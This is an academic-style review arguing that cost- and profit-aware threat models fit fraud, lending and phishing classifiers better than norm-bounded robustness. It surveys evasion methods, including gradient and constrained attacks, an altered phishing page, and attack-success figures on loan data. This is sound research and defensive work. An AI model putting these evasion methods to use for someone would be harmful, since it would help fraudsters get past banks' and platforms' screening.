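# Attack cost and attacker profit versus norm-bounded robustness in tabular and security data

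## Background: evasion attacks, tabular data and the norm bound

Banks, lenders and online platforms use machine-learning classifiers to screen payments, loan applications, accounts and web links. Each of these is a record, or one row of a table. The people who submit these records often want a particular decision, and they control some of the data. An evasion attack is a change to a record, made after the classifier is trained, that gets the attacker the decision he wants.

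How robust a classifier is to evasion depends on which changes we assume the attacker can make. In most research since 2013, the attacker may change a record in any way that keeps it within a fixed mathematical distance of the original. In a smaller body of work, the attacker pays money for each change and goes ahead only when he can afford the attack, or when it earns more than it costs. Both approaches use much of the same set of methods, which researchers developed mainly for images.

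### Scores, thresholds and what the attacker knows

A binary classifier assigns each record to class 0 or class 1, usually by computing a score first. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) uses f(x) for the score of a record x. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns class 1 when it is above 1/2. If class 1 is fraud, a payment that scores 0.8 is classified as fraud and one that scores 0.3 goes through. A bank can choose a different threshold, and a lower one catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers.

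The attacker starts from a record x that belongs to one class and looks for a changed record that the classifier puts in the other. In fraud detection usually only one direction matters, since a thief gains nothing when an honest payment looks fraudulent. The attacker also has to choose how far past the threshold to push the record. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, on work from 2013) points out that a defender can catch a record that barely crosses the threshold by shifting the threshold slightly, so its attacker drives the score as low as possible. Kireev and colleagues let their attacker stop at any record within his budget that flips the decision.

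Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it records and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Some black-box attackers see the model's score, while others see only its decision. A fraudster normally sees only whether the bank accepts or declines a payment, whereas the attacker in Kireev and colleagues' experiments sees the score.

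Researchers who test defences usually assume the attacker has full knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse is not always true.

### Four ways to measure a change

The distances in this literature nearly all come from one family, the Lp norms. For a change $v = x' - x$ with one entry per feature,

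$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose a record has three numeric features and the attacker moves it from (20, 5, 11) to (23, 5, 7). The change is (3, 0, −4).

| Distance | What it measures | Value for this change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many features changed | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 | the straight-line distance | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 4 |

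L0 does not follow from the formula, and it is not strictly a norm because doubling every change leaves the number of changed features the same. Researchers still use it as a norm.

The choice of p determines which changes a given limit allows. A limit of 4.5 allows the change above under L-infinity but forbids it under L1 and L2. Under L-infinity, the attacker could move the second feature by as much as 4.5 and stay within the limit, because only the largest change counts. Under an L0 limit of 2, the attacker may move two features by any amount. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes like items on a bill, and a weighted version of it is used later to model what an attacker spends.

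### The norm-bounded attack

A norm-bounded attacker may make any change whose Lp distance is at most a fixed number, epsilon. The standard attack looks for the worst record within that limit:

$$\max_{x'} \ \ell(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

Here y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from that label. The attacker tries to increase the loss rather than flip the decision directly, because a decision is only right or wrong and doesn't show which small change would help. A neural network's loss varies smoothly, so its gradient (the list of slopes, one per feature) shows which way to move each feature.

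The usual method for solving this problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for images. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current record.
2. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies beyond the distance limit, project it back to the nearest point inside.

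For the L-infinity distance their update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. What the projection does depends on the distance. With an L-infinity limit of 2, it clips the change (3, 0, −4) to (2, 0, −2). With an L2 limit of 2.5, it halves the whole change to (1.5, 0, −2). The 2013 attack of Biggio and colleagues already had this pattern of stepping and projecting, and they used it to slip malicious PDF files past detectors.

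A cruder related attack, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) named the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single full-size step. For a classifier whose score depends on a weighted sum of the features, that step is the worst possible change under an L-infinity limit. They tested it on such a classifier, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When every pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range, the error rate rose to 99%.

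Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their loss can have many separate peaks and PGD may climb the wrong one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD gets near the worst case on images, though it does not rule out a rare higher peak. The experiment also used only images, whose features are all continuous pixel values.

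### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training picks the classifier's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training records small. Adversarial training makes the average *worst-case* loss small, which Mądry and colleagues write as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

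The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches a set S of allowed changes, and the outer minimisation is training. In practice, the defender takes a batch of records, runs PGD on each, and updates the parameters using the changed records and their correct labels. The defender repeats this for each batch, so PGD always attacks the current version of the classifier.

Adversarial training gives partial protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on their one-step attacks and cut its error rate against such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained with the stronger PGD attack and kept accuracy under attack above 89% on handwritten digits and at 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In 2025, NIST still counted adversarial training among the three kinds of defence that have withstood serious attacks, but noted that it requires heavy computation and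 usually loses some accuracy on unaltered records.

In the min-max formula, S can be any set of changes the defender expects an attacker to make, not just a ball around the record, provided it can be searched fast enough for training. Most cost-aware defences for tabular data use the same formula with a different set.

### Why image research settled on a small distance

The norm bound came out of research on neural networks. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that they could make a network misclassify an image with a change people could hardly see. Such altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. The result was striking because the original and altered images looked the same, and a small distance between them was a convenient way to express this mathematically.

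Goodfellow and colleagues offered a more exact rationale for L-infinity. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not react to changes below the precision of its input, so an attack made only of such changes exposes a fault. Their explanation for the fault also depended on L-infinity. With thousands of pixels, many tiny changes in the right directions add up to a large change in the score, while the L-infinity distance is only as large as the biggest change to any one pixel.

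Later work treated the distance as a stand-in for human perception. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, relied on earlier suggestions that Lp norms approximate perceptual distance reasonably well, but acknowledged that no metric does so perfectly. The other assumption, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain, was that a small enough change should not affect the true class, so a changed answer must be wrong. For example, a picture of a panda still shows a panda after its pixels are slightly altered, so a model that stops labeling it a panda has made an error.

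A norm bound is also practical because it gives every research group the same precise problem, and Carlini and colleagues defend it mainly on that ground. They call the norm-bounded attacker "highly limited" as a representation of real threats, but they think a classifier that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. This assumes that a realistic attacker can make the same small changes.

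Security researchers such as Biggio and colleagues had wanted distance to reflect the effort or cost of manipulating a sample, for example how many words a spammer can alter before the message stops making sense. By 2018, reading distance as perceptual similarity had become so common that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that many papers took the attacker's need for stealth for granted. Perceptual similarity remains the usual starting point for images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, introduces adversarial examples as inputs that look identical and lie a very small norm apart. Critics of norm bounds dispute whether any of this carries over to a payment or a loan application.

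### What is different about a table

The columns of a table hold different kinds of data, unlike the inputs to an image classifier, which are all pixel brightness or colour values. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a record with a salary, an age and a marital status. Salary and age are numbers in different units, while marital status is a category whose values cannot be ordered, added or subtracted.

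Numeric features need a common scale when computing distances, or a difference in salary, measured in dollars, would outweigh a difference in age, measured in years. A common remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial classifiers, does this and sets an L-infinity limit of 0.1 on the attacker. Each numeric feature can therefore change by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, whether it is an amount of money or a count of past loans. This scale is based on how spread out the data are and doesn't account for how hard a feature is to change.

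One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into numbers by giving each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. With four device types a, b, c and d, device b becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) and device c becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). Switching from b to c changes two columns by 1 each, so the L1 distance is 2, the L2 distance is about 1.41 and the L-infinity distance is 1. Switching between any other two types gives the same distances. An L-infinity limit below 1 therefore rules out every real switch and allows only fractional changes, to vectors such as (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0) that match no device type.

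Some features in a table are beyond the attacker's control, and others depend on one another, as a loan's monthly instalment depends on its size and interest rate. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and identified mixed feature types and dependencies between features as the main reason that attacks designed for images produce unrealistic records when researchers apply them directly to tables.

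The classifiers also differ, since much tabular work uses tree ensembles, which add up the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree puts each record through a series of comparisons, such as "is the amount above 150 dollars?", until the record reaches a leaf with a fixed vote. A random forest trains its trees separately, while boosting methods such as XGBoost add trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier trees. Zeng and colleagues include XGBoost in their 2026 benchmark because boosted trees are still common in production fraud detection.

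Trees have no useful gradient. If a tree's only comparison on amount is at 150 dollars, cutting a payment from 200 to 160 does not change the score, but cutting it from 151 to 150 makes the score jump. The slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so PGD has no direction to follow. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, explains that an attacker can use more complex strategies built for trees, or can train a smooth substitute classifier, attack that, and try the resulting records on the real one. Defenders have the same difficulty, because standard adversarial training needs gradients both for the attack and to update the parameters.

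### Datasets that recur

A handful of public datasets carry most of the experiments on cost and profit:

- **IEEE-CIS** holds 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent.
- **Home Credit** covers about 300,000 applicants for home loans, and the task is to predict who will repay and who will default.
- **Lending Club** is a larger set of loans, 1,340,968 in the version that Zeng and colleagues use, of which 20% ended in default.
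- **TwitterBot** describes more than 3,400 Twitter accounts, each run by a person or a bot.
- **Twitter spam links** is a separate collection of web links posted on Twitter, for a classifier that sorts spam from harmless links.

Fraud is rare, so high accuracy in the results does not necessarily mean that a classifier detects fraud. On the full IEEE-CIS data, a classifier that approved every transaction would detect no fraud but still be 96.5% accurate.

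## The argument that norm bounds misdescribe attackers

Kireev and colleagues, who worked at the Swiss university EPFL, made an explicit case against norm bounds for tabular data at the NDSS security conference in 2023. They begin with a toy fraud detector that looks at only two features, the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. The attacker starts with a $200 payment from an Android phone and changes these features until the detector stops calling the payment fraud. They don't set their argument out in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

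1. A threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do and what he wants) should cover the changes that real attackers can make and would make.
2. For a record, whether a change is noticeable is either undefined or irrelevant.
3. The distance between two records does not track the effort of turning one into the other.
4. Some successful attacks are worth much more to the attacker than others.
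5. So a classifier's robustness within a norm ball, the set of all points within a fixed distance of the original record, does not measure its security.

They present this as a return to an older approach, since security researchers were already defining evasion by its cost in 2005 and 2006.

### Premise 1: a threat model should match real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues argued for this premise in 2018, mostly in the context of images. They asked anyone claiming that a defence improves security to name at least one real system that faces the assumed attacker. They also sorted attackers by the inputs each is free to submit, and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

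| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None that they found compelling |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras and guards |
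| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The norm-bounded attacker is closest to the first row. Papers often justified studying this attacker with the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works, which is already an argument about cost. They also suggested that an imperfect malware detector could still be useful if it relied on features expensive for the attacker to alter.

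One could object that a norm bound is meant to be a neutral stress test, not a realistic model of attackers. Carlini and colleagues defended norms this way, and several recent works defend norms, or well-defined tests in general, on similar grounds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concedes that norms model human perception imperfectly but defends them as mathematically explicit threat models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that a distance limit gives researchers a consistent way to compare defences, while an unlimited attacker can get past almost any of them. *Position* (2025), also about language models, warns that progress was slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes, and that the newer problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate.

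*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed recent version of norm testing. They agree that testing at a single epsilon is arbitrary. Their method finds the smallest change to each image that fools the classifier, then plots the share of images it still classifies correctly at every epsilon, separately for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. When they changed epsilon from the value used in a standard benchmark, 17 defences on the CIFAR-10 photographs moved at least five places in the L2 ranking.

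A stress test is evidence about security only if robustness to it carries over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow and colleagues intended the norm-bounded problem as an easily measured toy problem whose solution would generalise, but that the best solutions only optimised the measure and did not seem to generalise. Gilmer and colleagues took the handwritten-digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence under the usual rules, and altered only the background of each image. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries. These changes are far larger than the ones the classifier was built to resist, so they don't contradict its claimed robustness, but they show that the claim covers little of what such an attacker could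 do.

Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 critique, added a note that research on small changes can be useful basic science with later benefits for security. That seems right, and it supports studying norms, but it doesn't justify using them to certify a fraud detector. The case for comparability also applies to other measures. Scionis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but one could draw the same kind of curve for a fraud detector with dollars on the horizontal axis.

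### Premise 2: "noticeable" has no clear meaning for a record

Kireev and colleagues see no good way to decide whether a change from $200 to $201, or from Android to iPhone, is noticeable. They add that the answer might not matter. An attacker who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still gets it through has made an obvious change but stolen more money.

Distance is an unreliable guide to what people notice, even in images. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary, because slightly rotating or shifting a photograph changes nearly every pixel value (at least 3,010 of 3,072 in their examples) but leaves it looking much the same.

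To test sufficiency, they asked 399 people online to label small images. Some people saw the originals, some saw attacks aimed only at a classifier, and others saw images altered by a similar distance but meant to mislead people too. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Distance limited | Originals | Aimed at the classifier | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
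| L2 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 test, a team member edited digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. The results show that the usual limits allow images that people see as something else, though Sharif and colleagues note that they don't show that published attacks are easy to notice. If distance is a poor measure of what people perceive in images, the case for using it is even weaker for tabular data, where there is no image to perceive.

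But some attackers do need to look ordinary to a human reviewer. Sharif and colleagues point out that an airport guard who recognises a disguise can detain the person wearing it. In tabular data, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that automated systems or domain experts often catch records that break the dependencies between features. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) gives a usable definition of imperceptibility for tables, which is that changed records stay statistically consistent with the original data so that they do not stand out as anomalies.

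This answers the objection that the idea is undefined, but it doesn't justify the norm bound, because looking ordinary is different from staying close to a starting point. The guards in Gilmer and colleagues' example have never seen the banned visitor's undisguised face, and a fraud analyst never sees the payment the attacker decided not to send. A record can change a lot and still look normal, while a small change can leave a monthly instalment that doesn't match the loan. In the 2025 paper, the fast gradient sign method similarly stayed within a norm limit but produced records that visibly departed from the distribution of the data.

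Kireev and colleagues' approach could account for the human reviewer, since they suggest that the attacker could estimate his chance of detection and subtract the expected loss from his gain. In their main experiments, however, the gain is the full payment or loan amount, so their attackers lose nothing by looking suspicious. I would therefore narrow the premise to say that a reviewer responds to how suspicious the final record looks, regardless of how far it has moved from its starting point.

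### Premise 3: distance does not track effort

The clearest examples come from security. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that a spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than rent new hosting servers. Difficulty also depends on the direction of a change. Removing a signature from malware is easy and adding one signed by Microsoft is hard, but a norm assigns both changes the same length.

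They illustrate the consequence with four data points and two features. A classifier trained against an L-infinity attacker appears to get 75% of the points right under attack. The realistic attacker can push one point further in one direction than the norm allows, so the true accuracy is 50%. Training against the realistic attacker instead finds a boundary that gets all four right. They constructed the example to make this point, so it shows that the error is possible but not how common it is.

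The mismatch can be large. For the IEEE-CIS payments, Kireev and colleagues estimate that a new device type costs the attacker $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a new type of payment card $20. After one-hot encoding, all three changes have the same length under any of the usual norms, although the card costs 200 times as much as the device.

The obvious rejoinder is to put the prices into the norm. A weighted L1 norm multiplies each change by a weight and adds up the results:

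$$\|x' - x\|_{1,w} = \sum_i w_i\,|x'_i - x_i|.$$

A categorical switch changes two one-hot columns, so each column gets half the price as its weight. Switching both device and card then has a length of 2 × $0.05 + 2 × $10 = $20.10, which equals the attacker's cost. Kireev and colleagues also rely on this, since their training method searches a region much like a weighted L1 ball. The dispute may therefore be about weights rather than norms. Standardising the features is already a choice of weights, because it makes a change of one standard deviation count the same in every column. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) measures changes with a general "threat function", which includes the Lp norms as special cases and could include a cost function too.

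Much of this objection is correct, but some costs cannot be represented by fixed weights. A norm assigns the same cost to a change and its reverse, so it cannot represent the malware signature. The cost of switching a categorical feature may also depend on the starting and target values. Kireev and colleagues' cost function allows for both, and even their simplified training version can assign different rates to raising and lowering a number. Still, a weighted L1 norm would be a reasonable approximation for many features, and the practical disagreement is over whether the weights should come from the spread of the data or from what attackers pay.

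Researchers have not agreed on replacing norm bounds with attack costs. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) agree that norm limits from image research do not carry over reliably to tabular data, but their testing tool, AURORA, still judges realism by distance. It combines the Euclidean distance between the numeric features with a count of changed categorical features, and gives less weight to attacks beyond a threshold. Each valid category switch adds 2 to the count, and the threshold allows 2 for each categorical feature, so an attacker can switch every category at once without exceeding it. The count also treats a stolen card the same as a spoofed device.

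### Premise 4: successful attacks differ in value

In their conference talk, Kireev and colleagues remarked that two pictures of pandas are worth the same to an attacker, but a $267 payment and a $28 payment are not. Their example attacker changes the card, email address and billing country of the larger payment, which costs him $20, $0.50 and $14. If the attack succeeds, he makes $232.50, but the same changes to the $28 payment would lose him $6.50. A norm-bounded test sets the same limit on changes to both payments and counts both successes equally.

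A defender who wants to keep the norm could run the usual attack and then add up the value of the payments that got through. This would be better than counting successes, but it would still assume that the attacker makes the same effort for every payment. An attacker who cares about profit would put more effort into large payments and leave small ones alone. The sum would miss his high-effort attacks on large payments and include attacks on small payments that he would never make.

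This reply depends on attackers weighing profit in this way, as Kireev and colleagues assume. That is plausible for payment fraud, but less so for someone who wants to cause damage. Kireev and colleagues suggest that their approach would also suit problems outside tabular data, such as road signs, where the harm depends on which sign a car misreads.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument is strongest when the norm ball only partly overlaps with the changes an attacker can make. If applied to every column, Zeng and colleagues' L-infinity limit of 0.1 would exclude a device switch that costs ten cents but allow small changes to a count of past loans that the attacker may be unable to alter. A classifier could therefore pass a test based on this limit and still be easy to evade, or fail it because of changes no attacker could make.

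This also weakens Carlini and colleagues' argument that a classifier that fails against a norm-bounded attacker will almost certainly fail against a realistic one. The argument is reasonable when the attacker can change every pixel, but an attacker on tabular data may control only three columns out of hundreds.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a further gap between norm robustness and security: in what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences increase the error rate on unaltered data, which can make this attack easier. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here too. He thought that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error usually matters more than the number of errors. Both views imply that the defender needs to know how often attackers are present. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce,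 a defended image classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Norm robustness and security can still improve together. Chen and colleagues found that training with feature costs also made their classifiers more robust to L1 and L2 attacks.

The most serious objection to replacing norms is that a wrong cost model may mislead more than an arbitrary epsilon does. A figure like "$20 per card" looks like a fact about criminals, unlike a limit of 0.1 standard deviations. If the price of a stolen card falls to $5, a bank that relied on the old figure will be overconfident in its defenses.

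Kireev and colleagues answer that choosing an epsilon takes domain knowledge too, and that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If the classifier withstands an attacker who pays $5 per card, it also withstands one with the same budget who pays $20. But low estimates give the assumed attacker more options, and defending against more options usually reduces accuracy. Kireev and colleagues also say the main limitation of their work is the need to estimate costs, budgets and gains correctly. In one of their Home Credit experiments, training against an attacker with the wrong objective left a profit-seeking attacker better off than before. The sensible response is to report results over a range of prices, as Scionis and colleagues do with epsilon.

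### Must the true label stay the same?

Assuming that a small change leaves the true class alone lets researchers give a changed input its original label without checking it by hand. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. Goodfellow (2018), in the slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argued that some norms are better suited to this than others. He found a handwritten 7 and 9 that were close under L1 but differed by almost the full range of brightness in at least one pixel, so a moderate L-infinity limit would not allow one to be changed into the other.

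Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that the true label stay the same. They require only that the attacker be able to produce the changed record, because they consider any feasible and affordable change that achieves his goal a threat. This works well for payments. A payment with a stolen card is fraud whichever phone sends it, so switching phones doesn't change the label anyway.

Loans are a harder case because some of the features affect the label, which is whether the borrower repays. Suppose two applicants each earn $30,000, and the lender's classifier correctly predicts that both would default. One forges a payslip for $40,000, and the other finds a job that pays $40,000. Their new records are identical, and the classifier now approves both. Under Kireev and colleagues' definition, both have carried out a successful attack, provided the change was within their budget.

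Their prices do not distinguish the two cases either. Each extra dollar of income costs $1, and forged documents and permanent changes to a person's status are in the same $1,000 group. The gain in their Home Credit experiments is the full loan amount, which makes sense only for a borrower who never intends to repay.

Only the forger is an attacker the lender should worry about. His ability to repay hasn't changed, so approving him is a mistake. The other applicant has changed her actual income, which the income column is supposed to record, so approving her may well be correct. A useful test is whether the lender would still refuse the loan if it knew everything about the applicant.

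The distinction matters for adversarial training, which pairs each changed record with its original label. If the set of allowed changes includes higher income, training pushes the classifier to predict default for people who really earn more. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* describes the general problem that requiring more stability than a task needs can lead to incorrect predictions. A lender could instead leave income out of the set and verify payslips, which would stop many forgers without penalising applicants who got a raise.

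Honest records can also be part of an attack. Kireev and colleagues describe credit piggybacking, in which a borrower raises his credit score by paying someone with a good credit history to share an account with him. He need not forge anything, but he is no more likely to repay, and a lender that knew about the arrangement would still turn him down. Conversely, if the classifier wrongly predicts that an applicant will default, he might forge a payslip to get a loan that he then repays. He deceives the lender but causes it no loss. Kireev and colleagues' success rates exclude this case because they count only attacks on records that the classifier originally classified correctly.

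## Feasibility: which records an attacker can produce

Kireev and colleagues treat a changed record as a threat only if the attacker can produce it. The feasible set of a record x is the set of all records he could actually produce when he starts from x:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \{x' : x' \text{ satisfies } \Omega \text{ and } x'_i = x_i \text{ for every feature } i \text{ he cannot affect}\}.$$

Here Ω is the list of rules that every genuine record obeys. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use nearly the same definition, but they include in Ω the rule that fixed features cannot change, and they add a norm limit. Their attacker may make a change δ only if x + δ satisfies Ω and the norm of δ is at most ε. Many attacks on tabular data combine a distance limit with rules in this way.

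### Three kinds of limit

Some features are beyond the attacker's influence. Zeng and colleagues assume that a borrower can choose the amount, purpose and term of a loan and can misreport his income, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. A payment fraudster controls the details of the payment but not the platform's internal risk features. The attacker can't edit a few other features directly, but his actions still change them. For example, each new payment raises the count of recent payments.

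Every feature also has a type and a range. An age is a whole number between 0 and perhaps 120, an amount is positive, and exactly one column of a one-hot block holds a 1.

The last kind of limit concerns relations between features. On Lending Club, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{A\, r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}.$$

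A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the borrower asks for $9,000, the instalment has to fall to $298.93. A record with the new amount and the old instalment can't describe a real loan on these terms, although each number is plausible by itself. Other relations between features are inequalities, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

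Researchers often enforce only some of these limits. In their 2025 review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 38 respect types and ranges, 33 hold some features fixed and 28 handle relations, but only 13 do all three. Relations take the most work to enforce. Nineteen studies enforce them explicitly, and 14 of those use rules the researchers wrote by hand. Others rely on a generative model to learn the relations from real records, but the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the records from such models can break the rules.

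### The record and the thing it describes

A record summarises an object outside the table, such as a payment, an application or a web page. Security researchers call these objects the problem space and their records the feature space, a distinction that Pierazzi and colleagues applied to evasion attacks in 2020. A mapping φ turns each object z into its record x = φ(z). The attacker controls z, but the classifier receives only φ(z).

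Most attacks on tabular data search for a record that fools the classifier and leave the attacker to build an object that has that record. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) did both steps in *CaFA*, using a live phishing page that their detector had caught. The attack returned a record with three changes: the web address had 113 characters instead of 112 and 14 digits instead of 15, and the page had a function that sends form data by email. They edited the address and put the email function in a part of the page's code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, and the detector no longer caught it.

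An attack that edits the record can fail if no object has the resulting record. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. The attack can also fail if the object exists but no longer serves its purpose, such as a phishing page that has stopped collecting passwords. Attacks that edit the object directly avoid the first problem, but researchers have to design them separately for each domain. For loans and payments, the record and the object differ less, because many of the features are what the applicant or customer entered.

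### A feasible change can still be a bad deal

A record's feasibility doesn't determine its cost. Kireev and colleagues estimate that a new card type costs $20, so a thief can switch cards to get a $15 payment through, but he loses $5. An attack algorithm can also easily produce an infeasible record, such as one whose card is half Visa and half Mastercard, which no real payment could match.

Feasibility and cost are easy to confuse. Dyrmishi and colleagues define a feature as fixed if it cannot change by nature, such as a blood group, or if it is prohibitively costly to change. But whether a cost is prohibitive depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If a bank's tester freezes the card type because a card costs $20, the test correctly rules out switching cards for the $15 payment but wrongly rules it out for a $2,000 one. Freezing a feature treats any change to it as infinitely expensive,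 while a norm limit treats every change within the limit as free.

A single cost function can represent both feasibility and attack cost by assigning infinite cost to every record outside the feasible set. It still helps to estimate the two separately, because the feasibility rules come from the lender's formulas and database, while the costs depend on what the attacker has to buy or do.

### Putting the rules into the attack

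The gradient attack PGD has no notion of a valid record. One way to add it is to subtract a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity the attack tries to maximise:

$$\ell(f(x'), y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x', \omega).$$

The penalty is zero when the record obeys the rule ω and otherwise measures how far it is from obeying it. For the rule about credit accounts, a natural penalty is the number of open accounts in excess of the total, so a record with 12 open accounts and a total of 10 has a penalty of 2. The attack can then follow the slope of the whole expression towards records that fool the classifier and obey the rules.

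In practice the two aims interfere. An early attack of this kind, CPGD, did not lower accuracy on Lending Club for any of the five neural networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested. Their improved version, CAPGD, halves its step size when progress stalls, carries some momentum from one step to the next, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. After every step, it also repairs the record by recomputing each feature that a rule sets equal to a formula, such as the loan instalment.

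Simonetto and colleagues attacked only records of the class an attacker would want to escape, such as bad loans and phishing links, and counted every invalid result as a failed attack. With changes limited to an L2 norm of 0.5, their attack, CAPGD, cut accuracy on bad loans from 68.3% to 0.2% for one network and from 66.4% to 55.5% for the most resistant one. Across all the datasets, it succeeded on 6,597 records where two earlier gradient attacks both failed, and on all of the roughly 135 where either of them succeeded.

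CAPGD failed completely on a dataset of botnet traffic with 360 rules. For such cases, Simonetto and colleagues use MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate records and selects for a wrong decision, a small change and few broken rules. It needs no gradient but runs far more slowly. Their combined attack, CAA, tries CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails. On the botnet data, CAA cut one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. Two other networks kept some or most of their accuracy at the standard setting of 100 search rounds, but dropped to zero at 1,000 rounds. A network's apparent robustness on data with many rules may therefore only mean that the search was too short.

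*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks across five tasks in finance, healthcare and security, with seven defences adapted from image research. It covers only deep learning, so it omits the boosted trees common in fraud detection.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, later ran CAA on trees and on newer models called tabular foundation models. These are large networks trained in advance on synthetic tables. They classify a new record by reading it alongside up to several thousand labelled examples, with no further training. The table gives the share of bad loans in the Lending Club data that each model caught.

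| Model | No attack | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7% | 9.0% |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6% | 10.2% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% |
| STG (the most resistant neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% |

The foundation models are about as fragile here as XGBoost. An attacker can also use them as a convenient stand-in for a model he can't see. Attacks that Djilani and colleagues built against TabPFNv2 cut XGBoost's detection of bad loans from 67.9% to 32.7%.

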